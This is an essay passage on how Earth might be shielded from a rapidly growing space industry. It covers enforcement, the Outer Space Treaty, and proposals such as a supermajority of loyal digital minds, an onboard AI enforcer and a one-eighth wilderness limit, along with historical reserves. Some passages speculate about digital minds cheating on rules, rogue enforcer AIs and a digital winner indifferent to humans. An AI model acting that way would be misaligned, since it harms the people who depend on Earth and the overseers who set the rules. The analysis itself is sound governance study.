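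This calculation assumes that the competitors decide independently, but digital minds might not. If all 100 were copies of one mind and reasoned alike, they might all comply 99% of the time and all cheat the other 1%. Cheating could also spread, because a competitor that would have complied among honest rivals may cheat once it sees another competitor gaining from the reserve.

Protections for Earth also need someone willing to punish violators. Forethought argues that the inhabitants of distant galaxies would rather strengthen their own defences than spend resources punishing a neighbouring aggressor. Rivals in the solar system would have a similar reason to hold back, because a competitor that diverts its factories to police work falls behind those that don't. An enforcer funded by everyone would avoid this problem, but it would have to keep up with the industry it polices. Suppose it starts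 with ten times the power of the largest competitor and never grows. That competitor would catch up in a little over two years if industry doubles every eight months, or in about seven weeks if it doubles every two weeks.

### Policing the home system

Hanson expects the centre of a colonization wave to lose control of distant colonists once growth at home slows, partly because a distant target can dodge. If a ship can accelerate at a thousandth of Earth's gravity and is five light-minutes from an enforcer with a laser, it could be 1.8 kilometres off its expected course by the time the enforcer has seen it and the laser pulse has arrived. At Neptune's distance, it could be 4,500 kilometres off course. Fixed sites, such as a mine on Mercury, cannot dodge.

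Distance also gives offenders time to grow. A message to the nearest star and back takes about eight and a half years, in which a colony that doubled every eight months would grow nearly 7,000-fold. A message to Neptune and back takes about eight hours, in which the same colony would grow by 0.1%. So laws could still hold in the home system even if they failed on Hanson's frontier.

But closeness makes enforcement possible without guaranteeing it. The American and Chinese governments are less than a tenth of a light-second apart, yet no common authority governs them both. A lawful home system might also need protection from long-range weapons on the frontier, because a planet is an easy target.

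Competitors who are about to leave may be gone before anyone can punish them. An authority could demand a deposit, such as a claim to property near the Sun, and confiscate it if the owner broke the rules. This might deter a digital mind that left a copy behind to enjoy the property, but it would not deter Shulman's Locusts, who would give up everything at home for a faster start.

It would also be hard to stop them at the launch site. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a group with one millionth of a full swarm's power could collect the energy for a fusion-braked probe in about fifteen seconds. But the harm to Earth comes from the mines, reactors and mirrors that a racer builds beforehand, not from the probe's departure. These facilities take months or years to build, and an enforcer can reach them. If the authority can stop construction, it hardly matters whether the builders fear later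 punishment, but if it can only impose fines after the probes have gone, the reserve has no protection against anyone who plans to leave.

### Three ways to stop a competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines how competition can lead to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Assadi argues that only a world government, strong coordination among many actors or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent competition from leading to such a future.

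If we think each of these safeguards has a 50% chance of being missing when the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are missing is one in eight. Assadi treats a figure calculated this way as a lower bound, on the view that nothing else could stop the competition. For the figure to fall below 1%, we would need to be about 80% confident that each safeguard will be there even if the earlier ones are not.

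Assadi concedes that many policies that make countries less competitive persist today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But Assadi thinks such policies may persist because technology now changes too fast for selection to favour any one set of institutions for long. Once progress slows, competition may have time to remove policies that carry even a small disadvantage.

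If defence were easier than attack, competitors would benefit more than Earth. The owner of an asteroid could ignore its neighbours, but a rival could still darken Earth with mirrors near Mercury, and that rival would be harder to dislodge. Earth would therefore have to rely on coordination or a government.

Several proposals describe how such coordination might work.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
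|---|---|---|
| A supermajority of supportive digital minds | Most minds want to keep the arrangement and enforce it on the rest | Dissenters may multiply faster |
| An enforcer on every probe | A superintelligent AI travels with each colony and stops violations there | Somebody must already control launches at home |
| Delayed departure | Nobody launches until everyone has agreed on the rules | Industry can keep growing around Earth |
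| A limit of one eighth | Seven-eighths of the solar system's usable material stays wild | The permitted eighth is enough to darken Earth |

#### Minds that want the rule

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives, want to uphold the protections for humans, and would design later generations to want the same. Fewer minds would then be tempted to cheat, and more might report or stop those that did. This is the only proposal in the table that still works when the expected penalty is too small to deter cheating, since most minds would obey without a penalty.

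The supporters would have to remain the majority and keep control of most of the industry. If they begin as 99% of the population and the ratio of dissenters to supporters rises by 10% a year, the dissenters will equal the supporters in number after 48 years. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction, and ask whether we would accept the same limits for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration permits or require parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. If people could copy themselves before an election, the law might make each person share a single vote with their copies.

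Shulman and Bostrom are less sure that it is right to design minds so that they will consent. Parents already try to pass on their values through teaching and argument, but genetically engineering children to hold particular views would be more controversial. In defence of the arrangement, they point out that societies already protect groups that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The case would be stronger if the digital minds themselves endorsed the privileges, though a critic could reply that their endorsement means little if the designers built it into the minds.

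#### An enforcer on board

Forethought named its "nightwatchman" after the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which enforces contracts, protects property and does little else. The nightwatchman would keep enough power to defeat everyone else in its colony. It would inspect large factories and new AIs, and let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. Because it would already be in the colony, it could stop a violation without waiting for orders from a government thousands or millions of light-years away.

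The proposal has a serious reliability problem. If every colony used the same design, a 1% chance of a fatal flaw in it would mean a 1% chance of losing them all together. With ten independent designs, losing them all would be extremely unlikely, but the chance that at least one design was flawed would rise to nearly 10%. Forethought worries that a single rogue system could cause disaster if physics allows a weapon that destroys everything in its path at the speed of light. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless engineers could guarantee that the enforcer would stick to a narrow list of rules, because the same surveillance could also be used to crush political dissent.

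The greater problem for Earth is that it would need protection while the colonists were still mining Mercury, whereas the enforcer would protect the galaxy from them as they departed. Making every probe carry an enforcer also requires an authority that can inspect every launch in the solar system. An authority that strong could protect Earth directly. Without it, the competitors least willing to accept supervision would leave without an enforcer.

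Delaying departure has the same weakness, and it would also keep all the competitors near Earth. A ten-year ban on launches would give them time to agree on rules, but if it did not limit construction, industry that doubled every eight months could double fifteen times before anyone left. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also warns that serious delays can require more international agreement than anyone can achieve, since private companies want profits and governments fear that rivals will dominate space. It sees particular promise in deciding in advance how to settle property disputes and restrict weapons in space, which governments could start doing without asking anyone to delay.

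#### One eighth for industry

*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that humanity use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material for as long as economic growth remains exponential. The paper chooses an eighth because three more doublings would use everything. An economy growing by 3.5% a year doubles every twenty years, so it would have sixty years to stop after reaching the limit. A limit of a sixteenth or a thirty-second would give more warning, but small errors in estimating growth would add up over the extra doublings, and people might dismiss the alarm as premature.

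Elvis and Milligan argue that the limit would be easy to live with at first. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, and they estimate that an economy growing at 3.5% would take about 400 years to reach the limit. They want governments to adopt the rule long before then, because companies with mines to protect would resist it later.

Their sixty years depend on the growth rate. If industry doubles every eight months, three doublings take two years, and if it doubles every two weeks, they take six weeks. Six weeks might still be enough for machines that could negotiate and comply within days, but human governments would have almost no time to act.

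The one-eighth limit was meant to keep industry from running out of material, and competitors could obey it while Earth froze. Elvis and Milligan would generally measure a planet's use by surface area. Mercury has 11% of the combined surface of Mercury, Venus and Mars, so competitors could dismantle all of it within the limit and build a complete Dyson swarm. Extending the limit to sunlight would not be enough, because a swarm that evenly blocked an eighth of the Sun's light could cool Earth by about 9 kelvin. Elvis and Milligan allow stronger protection for unique places, but a rule meant to keep Earth habitable would have to explicitly protect both the planet and its sunlight.

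They also expect endless arguments about measurement. Surface area suits planets and mass suits most asteroids, but a company that wanted a thin layer near the surface would lobby to measure by mass. They propose letting the parties negotiate and trade, so that heavy use in one place requires restraint in another. They doubt that any central command could control the whole solar system for long, citing the Belovezhskaya Pushcha, an ancient European forest. Soviet authorities could override anyone who wanted its timber, but the protection weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed, and much of the forest is now at risk.

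Trading works well for asteroids, which are plentiful and similar, but it is dangerous for Earth, because wilderness on Mars does not compensate people who have lost their sunlight.

### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

The only rules already in force were written for governments launching rockets. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. *Star Wars*, from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, explains that lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers only governments or everyone, and whether it extends to material already mined. Common Wealth says the stricter interpretation was the usual one until recently.

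The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for activity in space, are less strict. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Stimson Center, a policy research organisation, objects that extraction implies ownership or licensing rights, and notes that China and Russia have declined to join. *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the White House proclaimed the solar system open to development and permanent settlement by American citizens.

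On either reading, Article II offers Earth little protection. A competitor could fill the space around the Sun with mirrors without claiming to own any of it. The article also makes it harder for humans to defend their sunlight, because it bars governments from using the usual legal method, which is to claim the path between Earth and the Sun as territory. Governments could still agree to keep that path clear, much as they agree on shipping lanes through waters that nobody owns.

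Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty addresses the problem more directly. It requires countries to show due regard for one another's interests in space and to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. They must also avoid harming Earth's environment by bringing in extraterrestrial matter, a rule that might cover a cloud of debris from a broken swarm. A country must consult others before starting a project that it has reason to expect will interfere harmfully with their activities in space.

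But a mirror near Mercury brings no matter to Earth, and growing wheat is not an activity in space, so the owners of shaded satellites would have a clearer right to consultation than the farmers below. Article IX also does not give the other side a veto after consultation.

The treaty has no police force and sets no penalties, so F in the condition above depends on what other governments choose to do. It holds each government responsible for its own companies, so it does not cover a digital competitor that answers to no government. Any country may also withdraw with a year's notice, during which an industry that doubled every two weeks could double 26 times.

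### If one side wins

Competition would stop threatening Earth if a single winner emerged. Δ would be zero for that winner, because the race would be over and using the reserve could not improve its chance of winning. It would then give up almost nothing by sparing Earth.

A single winner could emerge by controlling launches, since everyone who wants to build in space must first get there. SpaceX launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space and makes 94% of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), which compares its position to the East India Company's control of sea trade. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode from November, discusses how Starship could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and how the country might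 then stop its rivals from reaching space.

In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate that a leader could occupy the best orbits and lunar sites without using force, but that this would make a rival's trillion-dollar space industry only about 5–7% more expensive. To shut rivals out completely, the leader would need armed satellites that destroy rockets as they climb. A system covering today's launch sites might cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford that, and is already pursuing a similar system, Golden Dome, for missile defence.

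Rivals could launch more rockets than the satellites can hit, shoot the satellites down or threaten war on Earth. Stone and colleagues think there is about a 5% chance that the first mover gains a large enough advantage to dominate everyone else. They put 85% on a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still close, and 10% on a balance of power in space that reflects the one on Earth. If these judgements are right, the race would probably continue. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it, which would also leave its rivals in the race.

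Trying to end the race could itself endanger people on Earth. A rival that expected to lose its access to space forever would be like the desperate competitor in the last row of the first table, except that it might have nuclear weapons.

The leaders could instead form a cartel, and the podcast discusses how American dominance in space might shape a grand bargain with China. A closed cartel is more likely to keep to a rule because fewer members could break it. If each member has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, two members both comply 98% of the time, while a hundred competitors all comply only 37% of the time. But the cartel would have to keep out new competitors, many of whom would come from Earth. Its members might protect Earth's climate perfectly and still destroy every rocket that humans tried to launch, leaving people at peace but confined to Earth.

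Whether Earth stays protected then depends on what the winner or the cartel wants. A government of people who live on Earth has obvious reasons to keep the planet habitable, though not necessarily to treat all its inhabitants well. Forethought warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour. Forethought would prefer several countries to develop powerful AI together, rather than one country becoming dominant.

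A digital winner might have no such ties to Earth, and even the faint preferences that Christiano describes could decide whether it spared people. Those preferences might not change with time. Assadi observes that human values shift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but AI systems need not die, and their operators could restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. Humans might find an ally while several rivals remained in the race, but they would have nobody else to turn to once a single competitor had won.

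### Two older reserves

*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews proposals to protect other worlds and notes that their supporters often cite the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that governments can keep a whole region off limits. Twelve countries signed the treaty in 1959. It set aside their disputes over territory, banned military bases and let them inspect one another's stations. A 1991 protocol added a ban on mining, which no country has openly broken.

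A company that broke the ban on mining in Antarctica would probably have lost money even without a penalty, because ice almost two kilometres thick on average covers 98% of the continent and the same minerals are cheaper elsewhere. Fishing in the surrounding ocean was a harder test of such protections, because a boat could earn a great deal in one season and patrols had an enormous area of rough sea to cover. The treaty's members agreed in 1980 on a convention to regulate fishing, but in the late 1990s poachers probably took more Patagonian toothfish from these waters than licensed boats did.

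Britain tried to protect much more tempting land in October 1763, when George III forbade his American colonists to settle west of the Appalachian watershed and reserved the region for Native American nations, partly to avoid another expensive war. Investors had been planning to sell land there for years, and the Ohio Company of Virginia had received a grant of 200,000 acres in 1749. George Washington privately called the proclamation a temporary expedient and asked a surveyor to find him good land beyond the line.

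The expected penalty was far too small to deter settlers. A family could gain a farm, and risked losing only a cabin and a few months' work if soldiers found them. In 1767, soldiers drove settlers away from Redstone Creek, in what is now Pennsylvania, but many soon came back. The army began to give up its western forts because they were expensive. After independence, Americans no longer had to obey the king, and by 1790 Kentucky alone had more than 70,000 settlers.

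Early in a race, Earth would resemble the land beyond the Appalachians, since it is close, rich and immediately useful to competitors who have little else. If Earth survived until they controlled most of the Sun's power, it would be more like Antarctica's minerals, hardly worth taking. The rule protecting Earth would need strong enforcement in the first few years or decades, and might need very little afterwards.

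Both settlers and British officials undermined the proclamation. In 1768, the officials moved the line west by buying a large area from the Iroquois, although the Shawnee, who hunted on much of it, had not agreed to the sale. People on Earth would face a similar danger if whoever guarded their reserve could renegotiate its borders without them.
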